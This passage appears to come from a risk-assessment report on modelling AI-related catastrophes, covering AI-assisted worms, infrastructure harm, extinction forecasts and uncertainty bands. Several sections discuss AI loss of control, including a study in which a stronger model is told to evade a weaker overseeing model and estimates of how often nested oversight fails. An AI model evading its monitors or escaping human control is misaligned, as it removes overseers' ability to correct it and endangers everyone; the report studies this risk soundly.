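Older damage figures are less reliable. One dataset lists 17 worms between 1998 and 2023 that were each claimed to have caused more than $800 million in damage, including $65 billion for SoBig in 2003. If these claims were accurate, there would have been 0.65 such events a year, five times the rate in the table for losses of $1 billion. But the sources give no calculations, and estimates for SoBig in a single US congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti use the dataset only as evidence that less skilled hackers once released many worms and then largely stopped as security improved.

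The right-hand end of the curve depends on how much damage a worm could do. The GovAI study uses about $150 billion as a rough upper bound. The insurer Lloyd's has modelled three extreme worm attacks that cost between $85 billion and $193 billion. Extrapolating from WannaCry gives a much higher figure. WannaCry contained a switch that let a researcher halt most of the damage after seven hours. If it had been able to infect every computer with a vulnerable version of Windows and had kept spreading at its early pace for another 13 hours, it would have reached all 400 million or so. At the same cost per computer, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject this figure because spread slows as a worm runs out of targets, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail.

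The survey respondents allowed for much larger losses. The experts and the superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 0.1% that worms would cause $1 trillion to $10 trillion in total damage in 2026 if AI made no further progress. The question covered a whole year's damage, but a total that large would probably come mostly from one event, so F($1 trillion) would be about 0.001. Between $10 billion and $1 trillion, the experts' frequencies fall by a factor of about 130 and the superforecasters' by about 50, which gives tail exponents of 1.1 and 0.9.

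With exponents so close to 1, the assumed maximum has a large effect on expected losses. If F($10 billion) is 0.05 and the exponent is 1, worms that cause at least $10 billion in damage cost an average of $1.9 billion a year when the maximum is $150 billion, but $4 billion when it is $10 trillion. This may explain part of the gap between the survey estimates and recorded losses. The respondents' baseline of $10–15 billion a year is more than ten times the average since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti find it implausible. Halstead and Righetti may be right, but 16 years without a trillion-dollar worm is weak evidence against an estimate of about one every thousand years.

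The two curves with AI also assume that defenders do not respond unusually well or badly. AI can help software companies find and fix flaws, but users take time to install the fixes. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect the risk to rise for between two weeks and three months after a more capable model comes out, a temporary peak that a yearly frequency would not show. They are uncertain about the effect after that.

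### From dollars to deaths

To put the worm estimates on the same graph as epidemics, an assessor could divide the losses by the value of a statistical life. This value comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, a $10 billion loss converts to about 1,100 deaths.

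Plotting the experts' AI estimate at N = 1,100 would suggest a disaster with 1,100 deaths about every two years, but the worm may kill nobody and cause only lost sales and ruined computers. It would also put the cyber pathway 50 times higher at that point than Righetti's AI scenario for epidemics, which counts actual deaths.

If dollars and deaths have separate curves, the dollar curve can use the survey and the loss record as they are. The death curve needs a model of how a cyberattack kills people, and the most likely routes are through hospitals, power and water.

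The death toll from disrupted hospital care is roughly the number of patients affected, times their usual risk of dying, times the proportional increase in that risk. Suppose, using invented values throughout, that a worm disrupts the care of 50,000 patients, of whom 2%, or 1,000, would have died anyway. If the disruption raises the patients' risk of dying by a tenth, it causes 100 additional deaths. If one in five $10 billion worms had this effect, and such worms occurred 0.05 times a year, they would add 0.01 a year to F(100) and nothing to F(1,100).

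There is good evidence that worms reach hospitals. Halstead and Righetti cite reports that NotPetya infected every Windows computer in an American hospital network and nearly all of those in a group of Ukrainian hospitals. WannaCry hit England's National Health Service, at a cost of £6 million by one estimate and £92 million by another. These figures show that hospitals are exposed, but they don't measure how much an attack raises patients' risk of death, which is the model's most important input. That increase is also hard to measure. If 1,000 patients in a group would normally die, the total varies by about 32 in either direction by chance alone, so an attack that killed 50 more could go unnoticed.

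For power, the same calculation starts from the number of people without electricity. In a population of ten million, roughly 1,500 people die in a normal week, so a week-long blackout that raised mortality by a tenth would kill about 150. The increase would depend on the weather, backup generators and how long repairs took. Russian hackers have attacked Ukraine's power grid, so such attacks are possible. But Halstead and Righetti think causing physical damage through a cyberattack is very challenging, because it takes a much wider range of skills than releasing a worm. Their example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. A former head of the CIA put the operation's total cost at $1–2 billion.

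Two of SaferAI's nine models cover attacks on infrastructure, including energy and water, with one for small facilities and one for large. For large facilities, the simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 could not help much with the most sophisticated steps, but that a system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. They also estimated that more attackers would try if they had such a system. These two models are the most promising starting point for a frequency-severity curve for deaths, because an assessor could keep the estimates of attackers, attempts and chances of success and replace the dollar damage with a severity distribution for deaths. The worm survey is harder to adapt because it counts only events above $10 billion, and an attack that poisoned one city's water could kill many people while causing much less financial damage.

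The water route has the least evidence of the three. SaferAI does not model it separately from other infrastructure, and the GovAI study leaves out physical damage and harm to health. An assessor would have to ask engineers how long a plant could run unsafely before anyone noticed, and doctors how many of the people exposed would die. The routes also overlap. A blackout can stop water pumps and force hospitals onto generators, so a model that estimates each route separately and adds the results could miss deaths that occur only when several systems fail together.

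## Representing loss of control and human extinction

Epidemics and computer worms vary in size, so assessors can give each a severity distribution, but human extinction has only one severity, the death of all of the world's roughly eight billion people. That is the end of the horizontal axis, and an event that reaches it can't happen twice. A frequency of 0.01 a year for tank explosions means about ten explosions in a thousand years, but a frequency for extinction can't be interpreted this way. Forecasters therefore rarely give one. Instead, they give a single probability for a period of decades, such as "by 2100", which assessors must convert to a frequency before they can plot it.

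Loss of control is a cause, and extinction is one of its possible outcomes. AI systems that people cannot stop might kill nobody, a few hundred people or everyone. An epidemic that people start with an AI system's help might also kill everyone. The methods below also apply to that case.

### A point mass at eight billion

The simplest way to represent extinction is a point mass, a probability placed on the outcome in which everyone dies. If extinction has a frequency of 0.00014 a year, the point mass adds 0.00014 to F(N) at every N up to eight billion and nothing beyond. Plotted alone, it is a horizontal line that drops vertically at eight billion.

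The table adds this point mass to the epidemics in Righetti's AI scenario, using the lognormal severity distribution.

| Deaths (N) | Epidemics per year | Extinction per year | F(N), both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0053 | 0.00014 | 0.0054 |
| 10 million | 0.00053 | 0.00014 | 0.00067 |
| 100 million | 0.000005 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000004 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| 8 billion | Almost 0 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
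| More than 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a million deaths, the point mass for extinction raises the curve by less than 3%. From 100 million deaths on, it accounts for nearly all of the curve's height, so the curve is almost flat over the last two factors of ten on the axis. The flat stretch means that the model contains almost no disasters that kill more than 100 million people but fall short of extinction. A reader could misread it as showing that disasters with about 100 million deaths are as common as extinction.

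### From a one-off probability to an annual rate

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every year, at a rate h. Humanity's chance of surviving T years is then e^(−hT), the same expression that gave the chance of a run of quiet years. If p is the probability of extinction within those T years, then

1 − p = e^(−hT), so h = −ln(1 − p) / T

An illustrative 1% probability of extinction between the start of 2027 and the end of 2100 gives a T of 74 years and an h of 0.01005 divided by 74, or about 0.00014 a year. Multiplying h by a population of eight billion gives about 1.1 million expected deaths a year. Righetti's AI scenario for epidemics gives 28,000 a year, so extinction contributes almost 40 times as many. The two would be equal if the probability of extinction by 2100 were about 0.026%.

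Dividing p by T is close enough when p is 1%, but when p is 90% it gives 0.012 a year instead of 0.031. The two differ because h applies only while people are still at risk, and at 90% humanity would probably not last the full 74 years.

A constant annual rate doesn't suit AI, because the danger probably changes over time and surviving one year probably affects the risk in the next. Suppose the whole 1% comes from 2040, when a company switches on the first system that could overpower everyone. F(8 billion) is then 0.01 in 2040 and zero in all other years, whereas a constant rate would put it at 0.00014 every year.

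The risk in a given year may also depend on how earlier years went. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a race in which people need AI's help to monitor increasingly capable AI, but have that help only while they can catch and correct systems that stop cooperating. If people fall behind, they lose the help they need to catch up, and the loss of control becomes stable. Under these conditions, good oversight in one year lowers the risk in the next, while a year of bad oversight could lead to a permanent loss of control.

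### Forecasts from 2022 and 2026

The best-known forecasts of extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up its biological results with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields took part. They made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams, with money offered for persuasive arguments.

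Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the probability that it would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. Their answers give two points on each group's curve, at about 800 million and 8 billion deaths. The table shows the median answers Rose Hadshar reports and the constant rate each implies over the 78 years from the end of the tournament to the end of 2100.

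| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Constant rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% die | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.00028 |
| More than 10% die | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.0016 |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00005 |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0004 |

Extinction within five years would also satisfy the first question, so the gap between the two answers indicates the probability each group gave to a disaster that kills at least 800 million people but not everyone. For both groups, such disasters make up at least three-quarters of the probability given in answer to the first question. The gap is only a rough guide, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.

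The three dates also show that the forecasters did not have a constant rate in mind. Applying the formula to each period separately gives these rates for extinction:

| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2030 | 0.0000001 | 0.00002 |
| 2031–2050 | 0.000015 | 0.0005 |
| 2051–2100 | 0.00007 | 0.0004 |

The choice of rate greatly changes the result for 2027. With a constant rate, the superforecasters' answer implies 390,000 expected deaths a year, far more than Righetti's epidemics. With their rate for the years to 2030, it implies about 1,000, far fewer than the epidemics. For the AI experts, the two figures are 3.1 million and 200,000. Spreading the risk of extinction "by 2100" evenly over the period puts about a tenth of it before 2031, whereas the AI experts put less than a hundredth there and the superforecasters less than a thousandth.

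These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because participants stopped updating them a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel the 10% question between 19 May and 10 June 2026, with two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

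| Median expert, AI catastrophe killing more than 10% | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The constant rates to 2100 are 0.00027 and 0.0014 a year. In the rapid scenario, the rate is about 0.002 a year until 2050 and half that afterwards, so a constant rate would understate the risk in 2027. The headline results give F(800 million) in each scenario but not the height of the drop at eight billion, which represents extinction.

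The 2026 figures do not show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the earlier forecasts were not conditional on a scenario and the groups have different members. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports an earlier survey of the current panel, lists 277 experts, including computer scientists, people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The tournament's AI group was a tenth of that size.

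The panel also estimated the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. These answers imply a rate of about 0.04 a year both before and after 2035, so a constant rate fits this smaller event quite well. However, the event has no definite N, because either deaths or dollar damage can meet its threshold.

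None of these questions isolates loss of control. The 2026 question covers catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and the arguments in the tournament included AI-enabled biological attacks. Some panel members thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. An assessor who assigns the whole forecast to loss of control and then adds a biological pathway will count some disasters twice.

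### Why the groups disagree

In 2022 the AI experts put extinction by 2100 about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. Part of the disagreement was about how soon advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. That narrows the gap from ninefold to sixfold, so most of it has some other cause. (The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, which may account for a little of the rise.)

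The teams' written arguments suggest that forecasters disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone. Sceptics thought the logistics would be extremely hard, people would defend themselves, and an AI system would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places. The more worried forecasters replied that there were many possible methods and an AI system might need to succeed only once. The sceptics' arguments are stronger against extinction than against a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Consistent with this, the superforecasters and experts differed by a larger factor on extinction than on such a disaster.

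The forecasts may depend as much on who was recruited as on the arguments. Williams warns that the organisers found some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader quotes a finding that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Another notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

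Four months of debate did little to bring the groups together, and the institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Later results have not settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025. Such questions may never show whose view of AI risk is right, because the forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed on short-run outcomes.

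Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks themselves, which seems to favour the lower estimates. Among the AI experts, the top fifth by this measure, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, instead of 3%. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better on this measure because they were good at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. An assessor can decide whether to average the two groups or show them separately when setting the uncertainty band.

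### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to calculate a risk of this kind from experiments instead of asking forecasters. They define the Compton constant as the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence. They name it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who, in a story they call apocryphal, supported the first nuclear test after he and his colleagues put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives his figure as slightly less than 1 in 3 million, about ninety times lower. It also reports that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of Engels and Baek's co-authors, calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

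In the model behind that figure, a weaker AI called the Guard oversees a stronger one called the Houdini, which tries to evade it. The team had language models play both roles in four simple games, such as judging a debate or looking for hidden flaws in code. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

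1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The Guard therefore wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and one time in eleven when it is 400 points behind.

The overseers can try to improve these odds by working in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Suppose the final AI is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability but only 300 points above it at the game, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. At equal ability, the Guard has a 200-point advantage. With a single step, the Guard wins 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points each, the Houdini leads by only 50 points at each step and the Guard wins each one 43% of the time, but it has to win both, so its overall chance is 18%. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 16%.

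The paper reports success rates of 51.7% for debate and 13.5%, 10.0% and 9.4% for the other games, assuming a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game. The last two rates mean failure about 90% of the time, which matches the figure in the press. The debate game would have given a failure rate of 48%.

Engels and colleagues do not present any of these as a forecast. They write that more realistic games could yield an estimate of the risk, and they leave open whether this kind of oversight will work in practice. Their models evaded oversight because the researchers told them to. The calculation behind the 90% treats the steps as independent and assumes a 400-point gap and no other safeguards, so the figure is best read as conditional on those assumptions.

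Even a perfect estimate of the Compton constant would not be an annual rate, because it applies to one attempt at oversight. If a new attempt takes place every τ years and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after t years is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

This is the earlier conversion with τ in place of T. (One version of the paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the chance of keeping control grow over time.) With one attempt a year and p = 1%, humanity has an even chance of keeping control for 69 years. With p = 90%, that period falls to less than four months. An assessor needs to know how often people will build systems that require a fresh attempt, and how often they do so may depend as much on policy as on technology.

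### Harms that a death toll omits

Loss of control need not kill anyone. If AI systems permanently took over every government and army but left people alive, the death toll N would be zero, which cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Loss of control could also be much more likely than extinction. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated both probabilities from cases that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he combined the cases, the probability that AI would control the resources humans control now was between 5% and 60%, and the probability of extinction by 2070 was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The Compton constant is a probability of losing control, so it would be a mistake to plot it at eight billion deaths.

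Measuring severity by deaths also makes extinction ten times as bad as a disaster that kills 800 million people. After the smaller disaster, the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. If 100 million people would otherwise have been born in each of the next thousand years, extinction would also prevent 100 billion lives, over twelve times the number of deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a life is a harm comparable to ending one. Adding those lives to N would hide a disputed assumption in the total, much as converting dollars into deaths would hide the value of a statistical life. An assessment can state that N counts only people alive at the time.

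### Where to put extinction on the graph

Drawing the point mass on the main curve lets a government compare extinction with epidemics in the same units, and the area under the curve includes every death in the model. But the extinction probability, which is weakly supported, then dominates the total. At constant rates, replacing the superforecasters' 0.38% with the AI experts' 3% adds 2.7 million expected deaths a year, about a hundred times the whole epidemic estimate. Any improvement to the biological or cyber model would barely change the total. The flat line also looks as exact as the parts of the curve that rest on data.

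A separate panel beside the main curve can show each forecaster group's probabilities of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, as the group gave them. This avoids assuming a constant rate and keeps the disagreement visible. However, people will copy the main graph without the panel, and anyone who then compares the curve with a criterion line will unintentionally leave out extinction. What level of extinction risk could be tolerable is a separate question.

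Another option is to spread the probability over smaller disasters as well. This suits loss of control better than a single point, since an AI system might cause many deaths before people stop it. The tournament's participants also assigned most of the probability of more than 800 million deaths to disasters with survivors. But there is little evidence about the shape of the distribution. Suppose loss-of-control events that kill at least 50 people happen 0.01 times a year and the annual rate of extinction is still 0.00014. A straight line between those points on logarithmic axes gives an F(1 million) of about 0.001. If instead every event kills either fewer than a thousand people or everyone, because people contain it early or not at all, F(1 million) is 0.00014, about eight times lower.

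Smaller disasters might also change the odds of larger ones. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. A smooth curve through all severities would leave out this effect, because it implies that a disaster with 10,000 deaths has no effect on what follows.

Some people would rather give no number, arguing that such probabilities have no evidential basis. This view has considerable support, since nobody has seen a comparable event and the forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored for decades. Fortune quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that the probability of a takeover is very likely "more than 1%" and "less than 99%", and that nearly all the experts can agree on that. The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of expert. In a public survey described in the discussion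 of the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds rather than percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker for the tournament's participants, but added that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities.

The usual reply is that leaving the outcome out sets it to zero. This is true in a sum or a ranking, where a blank counts as zero, and zero is lower than either group's median forecast. On a graph, a careful reader will see the difference between a blank and a claim of zero. Freitas Groff also disputes that the concern is purely speculative, because even his lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000 by 2070, is not negligible when eight billion lives are at stake. His estimates are enough to justify including the risk, but they span a factor of almost 1,700, which is far too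 wide to support a ranking of safety measures that depends on the risk's exact size.

For the imaginary 2027 assessment, the separate panel is the best choice. Loss-of-control events that stop short of extinction should go on the main curve, however wide their uncertainty band, and the graph should be labelled as excluding extinction. Every total should appear both with and without extinction. Under Righetti's AI scenario and the illustrative 1% extinction risk at a constant rate, expected deaths would be 28,000 a year without extinction and about 1.1 million with it.

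## Drawing the uncertainty band

A single line through central estimates doesn't show how little anyone knows about where it should be. Righetti's baseline estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker has a 90% range of 0.02–1.4%, and forecasts of extinction differ by even larger factors. A band around the line can show this knowledge uncertainty but is easy to draw wrongly.

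### From one curve to a family

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) sets out engineers' standard way to draw the band. It uses "frequency" for how often something would happen in a long series of trials, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence. One number is enough to say how likely heads is on the next toss of a coin, but a prediction of the share of heads in 10,000 tosses should be a spread of possible shares, narrow for an ordinary coin and wide for a bent one. Kaplan and Garrick call this kind of prediction "probability of frequency".

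If we could live through the same year many times and record how often each death toll occurred, we would get one definite frequency-severity curve. Nobody can do this, so an assessor has a family of candidate curves and more confidence in some than in others.

For the biological baseline, a computer can build the family one curve at a time. It draws a value for each of Righetti's parameters, multiplies them to get an event rate, and combines that rate with a severity distribution to get a curve. After 10,000 repetitions, it sorts the 10,000 values of F(1 million) from lowest to highest. The 500th is the 5th percentile and the 9,500th is the 95th. Doing this at every N and joining the points for each percentile gives the band. Kaplan and Garrick read the 90th-percentile line on such a graph to mean that, at each severity, they are 90% confident the true frequency is no higher than the line.

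The table shows the result for a lognormal event rate with a median of 0.15% a year and a factor of 70 between its 5th and 95th percentiles, as in Righetti's range. It gives equal weight to the lognormal and Pareto tails considered earlier.

| Deaths (N) | 5th percentile of F(N) | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.00009 | 0.00075 | 0.0017 | 0.0063 |
| 10 million | 0.000009 | 0.000075 | 0.00017 | 0.00063 |
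| 100 million | 0.00000014 | 0.0000024 | 0.0000095 | 0.00004 |

At 1 million and 10 million deaths, only the event rate is uncertain, so the band spans a factor of 70. At 100 million deaths the factor is about 280, and at a billion it is more than 30,000.

Some curves in the family cross. A curve with a low event rate and a Pareto tail can start below another and finish above it. The 95th-percentile line therefore takes its points from different curves and may not match any of them. The area under it is also not the 95th percentile of expected deaths. To get that, the assessor has to calculate the area under each curve and take the 95th percentile of those areas.

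### Mean and median curves

The middle of the band could be the median or the mean, and for wide bands these are far apart. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of a lognormal quantity, its 90% range covers 3.29σ on a natural logarithmic scale, and

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The natural logarithm of 70 is 4.25, so σ is 1.29 and the mean is 2.3 times the median. The median chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year, so the mean is about 0.35%.

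Suppose a regulator limits the frequency of epidemics that kill a million or more people to 0.001 a year, a figure invented for this example. The median curve is below the limit, at 0.00075, and the mean curve is above it, at 0.0017. Both calculations are correct, because the true frequency has a 59% chance of being below the limit but could be far above it.

The mean is a better guide to expected harm than the median. Kaplan and Garrick show that averaging the possible frequencies, weighted by how likely a person thinks each one is, gives the probability that person should assign to the event. An insurer who priced cover for the epidemic at the median rate would expect to lose money. But the mean depends on the top of the range, where the evidence is usually worst. If the range covered a factor of 140 instead of 70, with the same median, the mean would rise from 0.35% to 0.46%.

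The choice between median and mean also affects the uplift. In Righetti's AI scenario, where the top of the range is 85 times the bottom, the same formula turns a median of 1.05% into a mean of 2.6%. The uplift over the baseline is 0.9 percentage points if the assessor subtracts medians and about 2.3 with means.

### Why the bioterrorism report gives 2,000 deaths

Righetti's headline figure of 2,000 deaths a year is lower than 3,750, the product of the central chance of an epidemic and the average death toll. The headline figure is a median of simulations, but that explains only part of the gap. If the simulations had varied only the chance of an epidemic and kept the toll at its average of 2.5 million, their median would also have been 3,750, so the death toll must have varied too.

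The table below uses the published range as a check. The first row multiplies Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic by a fixed death toll of 2.5 million. The second row uses the lognormal event rate from the previous table and draws each simulation's death toll from a lognormal with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million.

| Deaths per year | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
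| Death toll fixed at its average | 500 | 3,750 | 35,000 |
| New death toll in each simulation | 65 | 1,500 | 34,000 |
| Righetti's report | 146 | 2,000 | 35,000 |

The upper limits don't show which method was used, but the reported median and lower limit are closer to the second row. The fit is loose, so Righetti's distributions probably differ somewhat from the ones used here. Still, Righetti appears to have treated the death toll in the simulations as another unknown number, like the event rate.

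That would be correct if the range represented uncertainty about the average epidemic, but its limits come from real outbreaks of different sizes. The instructions to the report's reviewers also describe variability, using the example of an attack with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million.

Suppose everyone knew that such attacks happen 0.001 times a year. Expected deaths would then be 1,045 a year, with no knowledge uncertainty. A simulation that draws one death toll per run would return 10 deaths a year in 50% of runs, 100 in 40% and 10,000 in 10%. The median would lie between 10 and 100, at least ten times too low, because the rare large epidemics that cause most of the deaths appear in only 10% of runs.

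The same mistake would also distort the graph. If every epidemic in a simulation kills the same number of people, each curve is a flat line that drops to zero at that number. Fewer than half of the simulated tolls exceed 1 million, so the median curve is zero at every N above that. When each curve instead includes the variation in deaths between epidemics, the median F(10 million) is 0.000075.

The mean avoids the problem because it is the same whichever way the assessor classifies the death toll. The mean chance of 0.35% times 2.5 million is about 8,600 deaths a year, more than four times the headline figure. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in the AI scenario at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per death. Multiplying the median chances by the average toll gives 22,500 extra deaths and about $200 billion, and using the mean chances gives roughly $500 billion. A safeguard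 that removed all of the increase for $150 billion a year would therefore not be worth its cost at Righetti's $100 billion valuation, but would be well worth it at $500 billion.

### Averaging experts who disagree

Suppose two equally credible experts estimate the chance that an attack will kill a million people next year. One says 0.01% and the other says 10%. The arithmetic average is about 5%, which implies about 50,000 expected deaths. The geometric average, the square root of the product, is about 0.32%, which implies about 3,200.

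The arithmetic average fits a situation where one expert is right and nobody can tell which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 10%, and that possibility accounts for nearly all of the average. The geometric average makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same quantity with errors that multiply, because an estimate ten times too high then cancels one ten times too low.

The geometric average is sensitive to extremely low estimates, and the arithmetic average to extremely high ones. If the first expert lowers 0.01% to one in a billion, the arithmetic average hardly moves, but the geometric average falls from 0.32% to 0.001%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric average zero. If the second expert raises 10% to 50%, the geometric average rises only to 0.7%, while the arithmetic average rises from 5% to 25%. The arithmetic average seems the safer default for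 deciding on safeguards, because one very confident optimist cannot cancel everyone else's concern.

A third method, which Righetti uses for the reviewers, takes the median of their lower limits and the median of their upper limits. This can hide disagreement. If three experts give ranges of 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%, the group's range is 0.1–1%, the same as the second expert's. Mixing their three distributions with equal weights gives a range of about 0.015–6.5%.

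Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically, so they would regard lasting disagreement as a sign that people have different information. This is a useful ideal, and it suggests having the experts exchange evidence before anyone averages their answers. But Righetti's reviewers still disagreed after sharing a draft, because one document could not make up for careers spent reading different things.

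Some disagreements should stay visible on the graph, most clearly when the answers form two clusters and almost nobody believes the average. Righetti found this split among both experts and superforecasters in survey answers on whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could cause an epidemic. The question's wording may partly explain the split, because some people who were over 95% sure cited past pandemic strains, which would not necessarily cause a new pandemic today. An assessor should first check that both groups interpreted the question the same way. If they did, two labelled curves are more informative than one average. Separate curves are also more informative when the experts' curves fall on opposite sides of a limit, because the choice of average would then determine whether the combined estimate exceeds it.

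### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's 2022 entry in a charitable fund's essay contest, shows how much can depend on the average. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps to a catastrophe in which an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The average answers ranged from 57%, for the AI's power growing far enough, to 97%, for people having strong incentives to build such systems. The product of the six averages was 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%.

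Bates then simulated many possible worlds by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. One low answer can make the product small, and high answers cannot offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. More than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%. Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds in these worlds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not).

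The finding about the distribution is sound if the six-step model is right. When most of the risk comes from a minority of dangerous worlds, research that shows which kind of world we live in is valuable, and Bates recommends spending more on it.

The 1.6% is harder to defend. About one in twenty of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more. If each world is equally likely to be the real one, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean is the right summary here, and it is still close to 18.7% because the simulation picks each step's answer independently. The lower figure comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds instead.

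Bates borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. The method suits that question better because the average number of civilisations per galaxy can be a million even when there is a large chance of none, which makes the average a poor guide to whether any exist. Bates's simulations already produce the probability of a yes-or-no event, and averaging probabilities does not have this problem.

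The random mixing also assumes that a person's answers about different steps are unrelated. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to contain, in which case the mixing produces too few very safe and very dangerous worlds. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Drawing each respondent's answers as a complete set would preserve these dependencies.

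### How far to trust the forecasters

In October 2026, Todd scored predictions of AI progress against the previous 18 months (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

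Other forecast evaluations are less one-sided. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. That matters for the cyber pathway because SaferAI's experts tied their risk estimates to Cybench scores.

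Some forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress do not justify raising their catastrophe curves. The scored forecasts were about how soon AI would gain certain abilities, while a conditional curve assumes that it has them. An error about the date therefore affects when the curve applies but does not change its height. At least one forecast of what people can do with AI was too high. In the laboratory trial described earlier, the panel expected about five times as many novices with AI to succeed as actually did, so no single correction factor would have fixed both errors.

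Rare disasters give forecasters almost no feedback. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a certain disaster at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without the disaster would favour the lower forecast by only 1.1 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 such years. Scoring many unrelated kinds of disaster together would speed this up, but reaching 20 to 1 with 33 kinds would still take ten years.

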